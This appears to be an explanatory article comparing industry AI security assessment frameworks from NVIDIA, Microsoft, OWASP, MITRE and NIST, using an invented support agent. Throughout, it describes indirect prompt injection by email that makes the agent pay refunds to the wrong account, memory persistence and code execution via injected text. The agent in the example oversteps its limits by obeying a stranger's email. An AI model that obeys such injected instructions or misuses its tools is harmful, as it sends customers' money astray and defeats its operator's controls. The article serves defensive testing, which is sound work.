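# AI security assessment frameworks from industry: how they set goals, define scope and report risk

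## What an AI security assessment is and what a framework adds

A security assessment is any organised examination of a system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. It can range from a questionnaire to a simulated attack that lasts for weeks. Companies have long commissioned assessments of their networks and software, and they began to commission them for AI systems as language models moved into products. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google have since published frameworks for this work, as have the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. A framework is a structure for organising the goals, coverage, grading and reporting of assessments.

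Nobody has a good count of attacks on AI systems. *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, sorted roughly 9,900 entries that an OECD incident database gathered between August 2024 and August 2026. About 240 of them (2%) were attacks on an AI system itself. The database holds only incidents the press reported and has no category for such attacks, so the figure depends on one person's sorting. Two of the article's observations are more useful than the percentage. The cases with confirmed damage cluster in the later part of the period, and the attackers targeted the AI's inputs and what it was able to do, not the inside of the model.

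### The support agent

An invented example makes the frameworks easier to compare. A retailer uses an agent for customer support. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are other programs it can call. This agent reads customer emails, searches orders and internal documents, keeps notes between sessions, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval.

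Testers working for the retailer discover that text hidden in a customer's email can make the agent refund the wrong account. The attack works in 12 of 40 attempts. Security people call this a finding, meaning one documented weakness, with evidence, impact and a recommended repair. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated aim, is 30%. The retailer, the agent and the numbers are fictional.

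### Four kinds of test

The retailer could have bought several quite different tests, and some of them would probably have missed the problem.

In a penetration test, testers with permission attack a named set of systems and try to prove which flaws an intruder could exploit. Here they might try to read another customer's order through the search interface, or steal the key the agent uses to log in to the payment system. The head of security gets a list of flaws to fix. But the term is now also used more broadly. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online guide to AI security, begins by treating conventional penetration testing as a separate subject, then recommends penetration tests of agents across four layers, the first of which is the model's own reasoning. A buyer who orders "a pentest" of an AI system should ask which kind they will get.

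A traditional red-team exercise sets a goal, such as getting money out of the company, and lets the attackers choose how to reach it. They may phone a clerk or follow a delivery into the building. Most of the defenders usually don't know about the exercise, so executives learn whether their staff would notice an intruder and how quickly they would react. The exercise doesn't produce a full list of flaws, because the team needs only one way in.

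Benchmarks cost much less. Someone runs a model through a fixed set of inputs and scores the answers, which lets a buyer compare models. But a model can score very well at resisting hostile prompts without being tested with a refund tool, the retailer's documents or the agent's own notes. A similar test, which OWASP calls model performance validation, checks a model against the operator's own acceptance criteria. For security, it is useful only for detecting whether someone has permanently altered the model by tampering with it or its training data.

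AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting like an attacker or a user misusing it. Testers write hostile inputs, submit them through the routes open to an outsider, and count how often the system does something it shouldn't. The name comes from the older red team exercise, but the work is often closer to a penetration test, with many attempts on a known system. Some frameworks also use the term for tests for harmful or biased output, and OWASP's separate red teaming guide gives its own definition.

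The finding about the support agent comes from AI red teaming. The retailer learns from it that one particular attack works on this agent as configured today, and roughly how often, but learns nothing about attacks that nobody tried. According to *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next US administration by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, red teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas that the testers investigated, but not "safe" in general.

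### Why AI systems strain ordinary testing

With most conventional software, a tester who can trigger a flaw once can trigger it again. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same email may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If the testers had tried the hidden text only once, they would have had a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If attempts are independent, three tries would still have left about a 34% chance of missing the flaw (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and an attacker who sends ten such emails has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong refund.

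OWASP asks testers to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds, rather than a single pass or fail. It adds that rare outcomes still deserve attention if their impact is high. Long conversations also need their own tests, because a constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Even 40 attempts is a small sample. Twelve successes in 40 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. If the engineers change something and the next 40 attempts produce eight successes, the improvement may be luck. The 30% rate also applies only to the configuration tested, so it no longer describes the retailer's system if the supplier swaps in a new model. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and to repeat the test at regular intervals.

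Another difficulty is that a language model has no hard separation between commands and data. In an ordinary web application, a programmer can keep the two apart by sending the query to the database in one slot and the customer's name in another, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's email and the results of a document search as one run of text, perhaps with labels. Training makes it likely, but not certain, that the model will give each part the right weight. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the system takes in as part of its normal work, such as an email in the support agent's inbox.

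This changes how one has to test. If the retailer writes "never refund an account that does not match the order" into the system prompt, the rule is only more text that influences the model's output, and OWASP does not count a rule that exists only there as an enforced control. It advises testers to bypass the model and send forged requests directly to the layer that guards the tools, to check whether that layer enforces the rule. They should also send the hostile email through the real mail route, including its filters, because pasting it into a chat window tests a different system.

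The last difficulty is that harm can occur without any software flaw. When the support agent pays the wrong account, the refund program receives a well-formed request for less than $200 and pays it, as its programmers intended. There may be no defective code to patch, and the transaction looks ordinary in the logs. @IT notes more generally that a system can run to specification while somebody manipulates its output, so monitoring for faults detects nothing.

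Harm can also occur without an attacker. @IT mentions a drowning-detection system at a public swimming area that failed because of blind spots in its coverage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering making this distinction in its guidance on responding to incidents, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Industry frameworks differ on whether a security assessment should cover both kinds of incident.

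The severity of a finding is also harder to judge when there is no flaw in the code. OWASP gives the example of a user who talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a price. How serious this is depends on whether the quote legally binds the dealer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0 to 10 severity scale for software flaws, does not cover contract law.

### What a framework is for

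If the retailer had simply asked two firms to "red team the agent", one might have sent ten thousand stock prompts and reported the percentage of offensive replies, while the other might have spent two weeks trying to steal payment keys. Both would have done honest work, but nobody could compare the results or tell from either whether the refund tool was safe to leave on. A framework prevents this in four ways.

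A framework sets the goal of the assessment, preferably as a decision that somebody has to make. "Can we raise the agent's refund limit to $500 before Christmas?" is a better goal than "Is the agent secure?" because it has an answer and helps the testers decide where to spend their time.

A framework sets the scope of the assessment by listing which systems, components, techniques and harms it covers and which it leaves out. Scoping usually starts from a threat model, a written account of who might attack, by what route and to what effect. Testers also need rules of engagement, the agreed limits on how they may act, including permissions, data handling, stop conditions and whom to call. AI assessments most easily go wrong on scope, because testers are tempted to test the model and forget the rest of the system. MITRE includes the whole system, its supply chain and the people who work with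 it. OWASP wants testers to list the threats they did not test and to treat those gaps as findings. For example, if nobody examined the notes that a retailer's AI support agent keeps between sessions, the testers should tell the retailer so in the report.

The third job is grading findings. Severity is how bad a finding is in itself, on a stated scale; risk combines severity with how likely the harm is in a particular organisation. The refund finding might have the same severity at two retailers but a very different risk if one accepts email from anybody and the other only from verified business customers. If nobody stopped them, a thousand hostile emails with a 30% success rate would produce about 300 wrong refunds, or up to $60,000 at the $200 limit.

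Someone then has to report the result, a job that technical people tend to leave until the end. The engineers need the exact email, the model version and the 12 in 40 so that they can reproduce the failure and test the repair. A security lead has to rank the finding against the engineers' other work. Risk and legal staff, whose function many companies call governance, risk and compliance (GRC), set the security requirements and accept exceptions to them. They will ask whether the retailer owes anyone a refund or a notification. An executive needs only a few sentences, ending in a choice between lowering the limit, putting a person in the loop and accepting the losses. Customers rarely see more than a summary or a certificate, although their accounts are at risk.

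### MITRE ATLAS and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is one of two public references that recur throughout the industry frameworks. It catalogues how attackers work, which security people describe as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as initial access, and a technique is a way of getting it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. The July 2026 edition (2026.07) has 16 tactics. In August, *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a page by the security vendor Expel, put the total at 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, crediting the count to MITRE. The counts change quickly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a switch to monthly releases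 and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

The support agent's finding maps onto three ATLAS entries:

| What happened | ATLAS entry | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| The email carried hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated |
| The instructions set off the refund tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated |
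| Money went to the wrong account | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Realized |

The maturity label, which can also be "Feasible", helps users tell emerging threats from established ones, but it does not grade how much a finding matters to the retailer. The codes give each problem a common name, so that next year's testers can tell whether they have met the same one. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's short review, reports from experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. The vocabulary may yet split, because on 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy of its own, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which focuses on attacks against agents. NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December. The draft uses the abbreviation "SI", for "super intelligence", the current US administration's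 term for AI.

Industry frameworks cite NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* more than any other government document. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. It covers all kinds of AI risk, including security, under four functions, which the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* describes briefly: Govern (build a culture of managing risk), Map (establish the context and describe the risks), Measure (analyse and assess them) and Manage (set priorities and act). The 40 attempts on the support agent belong under Measure, and the decision about the refund limit belongs under Manage. Version 1.0 is still current, with a supplement on generative AI from July 2024. NIST is revising the framework and notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove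 the references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Under the framework, each organisation decides how many hostile emails to send, by which routes, and what to record afterwards.

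## NVIDIA's AI red team framework: one map for every assessment

The chip maker NVIDIA has a team that attacks the company's own AI systems before they reach production. It consists of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who break into systems with permission. In the blog post *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, NVIDIA described how the team organises its work and invited other organisations to adopt the method. The method centres on a diagram that is meant to have a place for every kind of assessment, from an automated vulnerability scan to a simulated attack.

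NVIDIA gives the framework four goals:

- Assessments address the risks that the organisation cares about and wants to eliminate.
- Testers know which activities an assessment requires and which TTPs it covers, and they can add new ones without changing the structure.
- Everyone knows which systems and technologies are in scope, so a test of a machine-learning system does not stray into the rest of the company.
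- All the work sits in a single framework that stakeholders can consult for a quick overview of machine-learning security.

These are goals for a whole security programme, and NVIDIA considers red teaming a small part of that programme. They would not help the retailer phrase the question of whether to raise the support agent's refund limit to $500.

### The layers of the map

Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) sits at the top of the framework, and NVIDIA's red team looks for three types of risk on its behalf. Technical risk means that a vulnerability or shortcoming lets somebody compromise a system or process. Reputational risk means that a model's performance or behaviour reflects badly on the organisation. Compliance risk means that the system breaks a rule, which can lead to fines or lost business. NVIDIA compares the three to coloured lenses on one light, because a single event can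 involve all three. For example, if an intruder used the support agent to copy order histories, the retailer would have a flaw to repair, angry customers and perhaps a legal duty to notify them.

The methodology divides an assessment into four phases, and NVIDIA suggests who could carry out each:

| Assessment phase | What it covers | Suitable team |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about the target, with techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK or ATLAS | Offensive security |
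| Technical vulnerabilities | Traditional flaws in software and infrastructure | Offensive security |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference, poisoning | Machine-learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses, bias, and models that do not reflect the environment they work in | Responsible AI |

The five model vulnerabilities come from academic research. Extraction copies a model by querying it, and evasion disguises an input so that the model misclassifies it. Inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in that data. Poisoning plants bad data in the training set. NVIDIA also includes harm and abuse, which extends a security assessment to failures that need no attacker, such as a model that works badly in one region.

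NVIDIA prefers to put all these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones. It reports that its security staff now contribute to academic papers and its data scientists receive CVEs, the public identifiers for software flaws.

Under the methodology is the development lifecycle, in eight phases. The right-hand column applies them to the support agent:

| Lifecycle phase | What happens | The support agent |
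|---|---|---|
| Ideation | People discuss what they need | The retailer decides that the agent may pay refunds |
| Data collection | Developers gather public and private data | Mainly the model's supplier |
| Data processing | Developers prepare data for training and use | The supplier, and the retailer for its internal documents |
| Model training | An algorithm learns from the data | The supplier |
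| Model evaluation | Developers check accuracy, robustness and other measures | The supplier, then the retailer's acceptance tests |
| Model deployment | Developers build the model into a product | The retailer connects email, order search and refunds |
| System monitoring | Staff watch the live system, including parts outside the model | The retailer watches logs and payments |
| End-of-life | The organisation retires the system | The retailer revokes keys and deletes the agent's notes |

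The phases depend on each other, so an intruder who compromises one can probably affect others. The diagram also includes the technology stack, the corporate network and the internet. NVIDIA is flexible about where each product goes on the diagram, as long as everything has a place.

### Working through the map

NVIDIA's first example is about two Python functions, exec and eval, which run text as code. Developers use them to let a language model draw charts or do calculations by writing Python that the application then runs. An attacker who gets a prompt injection into the model's input can therefore run code on the server. The model follows hostile text, which is a problem for machine-learning researchers, and the application runs whatever the model writes, which any offensive security tester would recognise as a flaw. Both columns of the map apply, so a team that looked at only one might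 fix only part of the problem.

The mistake still recurs, even though NVIDIA's framework includes it. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, published in October 2025 after the team had assessed dozens of AI applications, calls it one of the most serious and recurring issues. The paper recommends treating the model's reply as a request and matching it to a fixed list of permitted functions. If an application has to run generated code, the paper recommends doing so in an isolated environment.

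The lifecycle also shows where to put security boundaries. Researchers often save models as "pickles", a Python file format that can run code when somebody opens the file. A company could allow pickles in development but block them everywhere else, and require developers to convert production models to a safer format such as ONNX. NVIDIA would rather avoid pickles altogether, but accepts that security usually involves compromises.

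Privilege tiers apply the same idea to infrastructure. Several common development tools, including MLflow and TensorBoard, have no login by default, so anyone who can reach them over the network can use them. NVIDIA asks teams to know which tools lack a login and to set network rules accordingly, so that an intruder on one machine can't move through the whole pipeline. It doesn't ask for a login on every tool.

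The map can also support a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an incident without touching any system. In one of NVIDIA's scenarios, a customer asks about personal information that a company downloaded as part of a dataset and used to train several models. The incident may not involve an intruder. The problem starts in data collection and affects every model trained on the dataset. GRC staff will want to know whether the company had the right to hold the data, and the machine-learning researchers have to work out whether an outsider could recover the customer's details from a model. The company may discover during the exercise that nobody recorded which models used which data.

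In another scenario, somebody is scanning the internal network from the server that hosts a language model. The offensive security team would start by asking how the intruder got onto the server and why the server can reach the internal network, as in a conventional break-in. The intruder may also have altered the model, so NVIDIA wants participants to ask who is responsible for the models and whether that person would notice a change. Most of NVIDIA's scenarios involve several boxes, even if they seem at first to belong in one.

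### The support agent on the map

The retailer's refund finding also spreads across the map:

| Layer | Where the finding belongs | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GRC | Technical risk; reputational risk if customers complain; compliance risk if the payments break a rule | Risk and legal staff, management |
| Methodology | Model vulnerabilities (the model obeys the email) and technical vulnerabilities (the refund program accepts the wrong account) | Machine-learning and offensive security specialists |
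| Lifecycle | Model deployment, system monitoring | Developers of the agent, staff who watch payments |
| Technology stack | Email intake, agent software, refund program | The owner of each system |
| Networks | A message from the internet triggers a payment inside the company | Network security |

Without this, the testers might have sent the finding only to whoever writes the system prompt, and not to the owner of the refund program, who can make the program compare the account with the order.

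The map has gaps, though. NVIDIA's list of five model vulnerabilities omits prompt injection, although the post elsewhere treats it as a problem that spans the model and technical columns. The post doesn't mention agents, and the map has no obvious place for the notes the support agent keeps between sessions or for its authority to spend money. NVIDIA designed the map so that users can extend it, but they first have to notice what is missing.

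### Does the map communicate risk?

NVIDIA describes the framework as a place to communicate risk to the owners of affected systems and to the people who set policy. For the refund finding, the map shows where the problem is and whom to tell, but not how bad it is. NVIDIA writes that teams can have technical vulnerabilities "risk-rated accordingly", but gives no severity scale, no threshold at which a finding should block a release and no template for a report. Two assessors could agree on every row of the table above and still disagree about whether the finding is critical or minor. An executive would need to know about the 12 successes in 40 attempts and the $200 limit, but the map shows neither.

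NVIDIA answers that its methodology "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" but organises them, and that an organisation may already have mature ways to manage risk. This defence is reasonable for a large company with a GRC department and a rating scheme that everyone already uses. A retailer without them gets a good list of people to contact but must find a severity scale elsewhere, so the framework works better as an index of findings than as a way of reporting risk.

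### Security red teaming and content red teaming

The original framework treats harm and abuse as one phase of a security assessment. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) separates security red teaming more sharply from content-based red teaming. Security red teaming tests whether an attack can violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system around it. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can manipulate a model into output that breaks the rules for its behaviour, such as bigoted text, instructions for a crime or promises on the owner's behalf. People with a security background judge the impact of security findings, while content findings usually need an ethics team, lawyers or other specialists.

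The wrong refund is a security finding because the attacker corrupts a payment. If a similar email made the agent promise a customer a free television, that would be a content finding, and the retailer's lawyers would have to decide whether the promise is binding.

NVIDIA also partly disagrees with OWASP's advice to measure success rates. It thinks red teaming isn't supposed to quantify security, because a single failure proves that the failure is possible, and repeatability matters little when looking for new weaknesses. That makes sense for discovery, but the retailer also needs the rate, because it can't estimate its losses just from knowing that a wrong refund is possible. NVIDIA automates the repetition. Once a tester has found an exploit, the company can store it in garak, its open-source scanner, and try it on other models.

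The same post gives a rough rule for judging how serious a harm is. A harm that appears after a single one-sentence message is often more worrying than one that takes a long, complicated conversation. NVIDIA uses the results in the documentation it publishes with its models and in its release decisions, and says it postpones a release if the model falls short of expectations.

### Following an attack through an agent

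NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) adds the order in which an attack unfolds, which a map of components doesn't show. The five stages are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Someone attacking the support agent might first send harmless emails to learn how it replies (recon), then send one with hidden instructions (poison). The model reads them and calls the refund tool with the attacker's account number (hijack). If the agent copies the instructions into its notes, they can influence later sessions (persist). The impact is the refund paid to the attacker. For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop in which the attacker uses one success to reach other data or rewrite the agent's goals.

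The retailer can break this chain at any stage, and NVIDIA lists defences for each. The retailer could clean text before the agent saves it to its notes, or check that every refund matches the customer's original request. The earlier map had no box for the notes, but they now have their own stage.

How hard such defences are to design depends partly on how much freedom the model has. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (2025) defines four levels:

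- Level 0: one request produces one call to one model.
- Level 1: the system makes several calls in a fixed order.
- Level 2: the model makes choices at fixed points.
- Level 3: the model decides freely when and how to use its tools, and can revise its own plan.

Most of the danger from an agent comes from the tools it can use. A higher autonomy level makes it harder to predict where untrusted data will go, but does not in itself mean more risk. A very autonomous agent with no sensitive tools can do little worse than misinform people.

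The support agent is probably at level 3, and its refund tool is clearly sensitive. At this level NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data and "taint tracing", which means marking a run once it has received such data, then blocking sensitive tools or requiring new approval to use them. Every run starts with an email from a customer, so every refund would need approval, and the agent would no longer save the retailer much work. Automatically checking the account against the order looks like a better choice for small refunds.

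*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses severity, which the red team's map leaves open. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, argue that CVSS still suits security vulnerabilities but can't capture the harm an agent may do to users. A weakness in one component, such as untrusted data reaching a tool, may look minor there but cause serious harm once other components act on it. The researchers therefore assess the whole system's risk from the risks of its parts and how those risks compound. They tried this approach on an NVIDIA research assistant and released records of 10,796 complete runs. The security part includes 2,596 runs without defences and 2,600 with them, so other researchers can compare the two.

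Ghosh and colleagues also reunite safety and security, which NVIDIA had separated nine months earlier. They treat safety as the overall goal and a security failure as one of several causes of harm, and use "agentic risk" for both. An agent that misreads an order and one that obeys a hostile email can both send money to the same wrong account. The distinction still helps decide who should test the agent, but it is less useful for deciding how much the loss matters.

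By 2026 the red team was writing mostly about controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) reports on six months of assessments. The exploitable agents typically had poor control over who could use them, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound connections, and passwords or keys in plain text. System prompt instructions and second models acting as judges routinely failed to stop the testers. NVIDIA ranks its recommended controls in rough order of importance, but it doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often each problem occurred. The ranking also doesn't suit every agent. The first control, restricting access to specific, authenticated users, is hard to apply to an agent that reads a mailbox any customer can write to.

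NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (2026), prompted partly by reports that summer of agents going beyond their intended boundaries, offers another map, which shows where to put controls. The model and the software that runs it as an agent may propose an action, but a separate layer, the secure runtime, decides whether to allow it. The post also fills a gap in the original framework by requiring anyone who makes a security claim to state which paths it covers, what it assumes and what it excludes. NVIDIA offers such a runtime, OpenShell, and its *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* blog series included posts in October 2026 about OpenShell and a related product, Sentry, though the argument for controls outside the model doesn't depend on buying either.

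### How NVIDIA grades its models

NVIDIA has a numerical scale, but it is in a separate document from the red team's framework. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assesses its AI products from August 2025. NVIDIA defines frontier models as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. It says it isn't developing any, but it applies the process to its other models and would also use it for frontier models.

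A preliminary assessment gives each model a grade from MR1 to MR5 ("MR" stands for model risk). It looks at three criteria, and the highest result counts:

| Grade | Examples of use | Examples of capability | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail | Object detection | Model behind an interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Financial services | Text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
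| MR3 | Healthcare | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document mitigations and review them periodically |
| MR4 | Defence | Biometric identification | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment; a business unit leader approves |
| MR5 | None given | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment; an independent committee approves |

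The support agent pays refunds without approval, so on a plain reading it gets MR5, the same grade as a frontier model. Working in retail and generating text would otherwise put it at MR1 or MR2. Ordinary safeguards don't lower a grade, but technical limits on how people can use the model may. Having a person approve each refund would presumably lower it too. The grade determines how much scrutiny a product gets before anyone has found a flaw in it, and doesn't rate the severity of findings.

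The detailed assessment comes closer to one. It scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. The harder a hazard is to detect or predict, the higher its score. The result lies between 1 and 64.

The formula leaves a lot of room for judgement when applied to the refund finding. One assessor might rate it as highly probable (4), permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and hard to detect and uniform (1 + 1), for a score of 32. Another might rate it as medium probability (3), intermittent and rapid (1 + 1), and easy to detect and localised (0.5 + 0.5), for a score of 6. The formula includes neither the refund limit nor the number of customers affected, so a $2 loss and a $2 million loss can get the same score.

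Simkin and colleagues give a worked example in which an adversarial prompt makes a model produce disinformation. The score falls from 49 to 5 after the developers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of requests and add a hidden watermark. No combination of the published values produces 49 (the nearest result is 48), so the numbers are probably illustrative. They consider a hazard's exact score less informative than comparisons across models and types of risk. Such comparisons are useful only if different teams choose their values in the same way.

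The document also doesn't give a score above which NVIDIA would refuse to release a product. This is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies, including NVIDIA, against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers judged published commitments, so a company may have stricter internal limits, but a customer has no way to check.

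## Microsoft's threat model and severity ratings

Unlike NVIDIA's red team, Microsoft publishes a table that assigns a severity level to a reported AI vulnerability. The table comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives reports of flaws in the company's products. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, has its own scheme for describing what it finds. Its January 2025 white paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explains the scheme. An assessor needs the red team's scheme to help look for vulnerabilities and the MSRC's table to grade them.

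### Five parts of an attack

The red team describes each finding in terms of five parts. It calls the scheme an ontology, which here just means a fixed list of the things involved and how they relate. Microsoft uses it to interpret and share very different findings in one format. The right-hand column applies it to the support agent:

| Part | Meaning | The refund finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application under test | The agent with its mailbox, order search, notes and refund tool |
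| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A fraudster who can send email to the retailer |
| TTPs | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the exact steps | Indirect prompt injection by email, then a call to the refund tool |
| Weakness | Whatever makes the attack possible | The model obeys text in an email; the refund program doesn't compare the account with the order |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Up to $200 goes to the wrong account |

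An attack can involve several weaknesses and impacts, as this one does. The red team maps tactics and techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can, so the retailer could copy the ATLAS codes for prompt injection and tool invocation into the TTPs row.

Unlike most security threat models, which assume a hostile actor, Microsoft's also allows a benign one, an ordinary user who runs into a failure without looking for it. Suppose a customer forwards an old email thread about a present she bought with her brother, and the agent sends the refund to him because the thread contains his bank details. The TTPs row now records only that a customer forwarded a thread, but the refund program has the same weakness as before, and the money again goes to the wrong account. A retailer that writes up both cases in this format can see that checking the account against the order would deal with both.

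Including benign actors also lets the red team use a single scheme for security and for what Microsoft calls responsible AI. The impact can be a stolen password or a hateful image. NVIDIA's original framework gave harm and abuse a separate phase and suggested a separate team for it, whereas Microsoft describes its red team as one of the first in the industry to cover both fields. Such a team needs a wide range of skills. One of the white paper's case studies is about how a chatbot answers a user in distress, which an expert in network intrusion may be poorly qualified to judge.

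The ontology has no fields for severity, likelihood or how often an attack worked, so the retailer would have to add that the attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts.

### More than 80 operations

Microsoft says its red team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model, which helps explain why the team's advice is mostly about systems.

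This is a lot of practical experience, but it is also a company's account of tests on its own products. Microsoft decided which products to test and which five case studies to publish. The white paper doesn't give the number of findings, their severity or the share that engineers fixed before release. The breakdown shows where the team worked, so it can't be used to judge whether plugins are riskier than copilots. The case studies are good evidence that certain failures happen in real products, but weak evidence of how common they are. Outside researchers have also questioned how much red teaming can show in general. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) warns that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

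### Deciding where to look

Of the white paper's eight lessons, the most important for scope is to start with what the system can do and where people use it. The red team recommends listing the harms that could occur in practice, then working backwards to the attacks that might cause them. A team that starts from attack techniques may show that several work without finding anything the system's owner cares about.

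What people use a system for can matter more than which model it contains. The same model could help someone write short stories or summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake in a medical summary can do far more damage. The model's capability also affects which attacks are worth trying. A large model may be able to decode an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A small model may be safer from this attack because it can't decode the instruction.

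For the support agent, this approach gives the testers a short list of risks to check: the agent could pay the wrong person, show one customer another's orders, or save hostile text in its notes. Testing whether the underlying model would explain how to make a weapon is its supplier's job, and the retailer probably shouldn't spend much of its budget on it.

The red team also advises testing the whole system, using whatever method is easiest. Academic research on attacking models often relies on gradients, calculations that show how to change an input slightly to get a different output and that usually require access to the inside of the model. An attacker who can write a persuasive email doesn't need gradients, and one who finds old software on the server may not need to involve the model at all. Testers who have only a copy of the model and a gradient-based attack would miss both of these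 attacks.

Another lesson is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking because red teamers look beyond harms that somebody has already defined, to new ones and ones that arise only in one setting. Microsoft's example is an operation that examined whether a language model had risky powers of persuasion. But once testers have found a problem such as the wrong refund, the retailer can turn it into a small benchmark and run it after every change, much as NVIDIA does with garak.

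### Two case studies

Two of the white paper's case studies show how much the work can vary within a single framework. In one, Microsoft reports that an application that uses generative AI to process videos contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling video and audio. The old version had a well-known type of flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach internal addresses that the attacker cannot. A specially prepared file could trigger such requests, and an attacker might use them to gain more privileges in the system.

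The scope had to include a component unrelated to language models, because even ten thousand hostile prompts would never have revealed the flaw. The actor was hostile, the method was conventional penetration testing, and one successful request was enough proof. The repair is easy to check by testing whether the same file still triggers the request after the update.

In the other case study, the red team examined a text-to-image generator for gender bias. The actor was an average user who meant no harm. The testers wrote prompts describing people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning their gender. They generated many images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was images that could reinforce stereotypes.

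A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary proves very little, because the problem only appears if the generator produces that combination most of the time. The testers therefore had to repeat each prompt and count the results. They also needed a standard to compare the count with, which the video application didn't require. The standard could be that men and women appear equally often as bosses, or that they appear in the proportions found in real offices, and the same images could meet one standard and fail the other. A software update is unlikely to settle the matter, because even after retraining somebody has to count again and decide whether the new proportion is acceptable.

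The support agent's refund problem falls between the two. As with the image generator, the testers need repeated attempts to measure how often the model follows the email's instructions. But it is clear which account should have received the money, and the missing check in the refund program is an ordinary flaw that can be fixed in the usual way.

### The 2021 risk assessment guidance

Microsoft published guidance on rating AI risks before generative AI products were common. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues wrote a supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", a list that defines what counts as a security bug and how severe each kind is. The supplement was meant to help staff sort reports about machine-learning systems. On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft says a company needs such a list before it can pay outsiders for reports, so that everyone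 means the same thing by "bug".

Microsoft's *AI risk assessment* was for other organisations. In an earlier survey of 28 businesses, 25 told the company they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The launch post, *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), explains that Microsoft adapted existing practice instead of inventing a new process because security staff were already overwhelmed.

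The guidance takes controls from ISO 27001:2013, an international standard for managing information security, and applies them to each stage of building and running an AI system. Each control has an objective, a description of the threat and advice on putting it in place. For data collection, for example, Microsoft asks organisations to keep a list of trusted sources and to get a manager's approval before using any other. Microsoft suggests repeating the assessment regularly to find gaps and track progress. It tells organisations without a working security programme to build one first.

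Severity here depends on what the AI system does and which data it handles. There are five suggested levels:

| Level | Examples of systems at this level |
|---|---|
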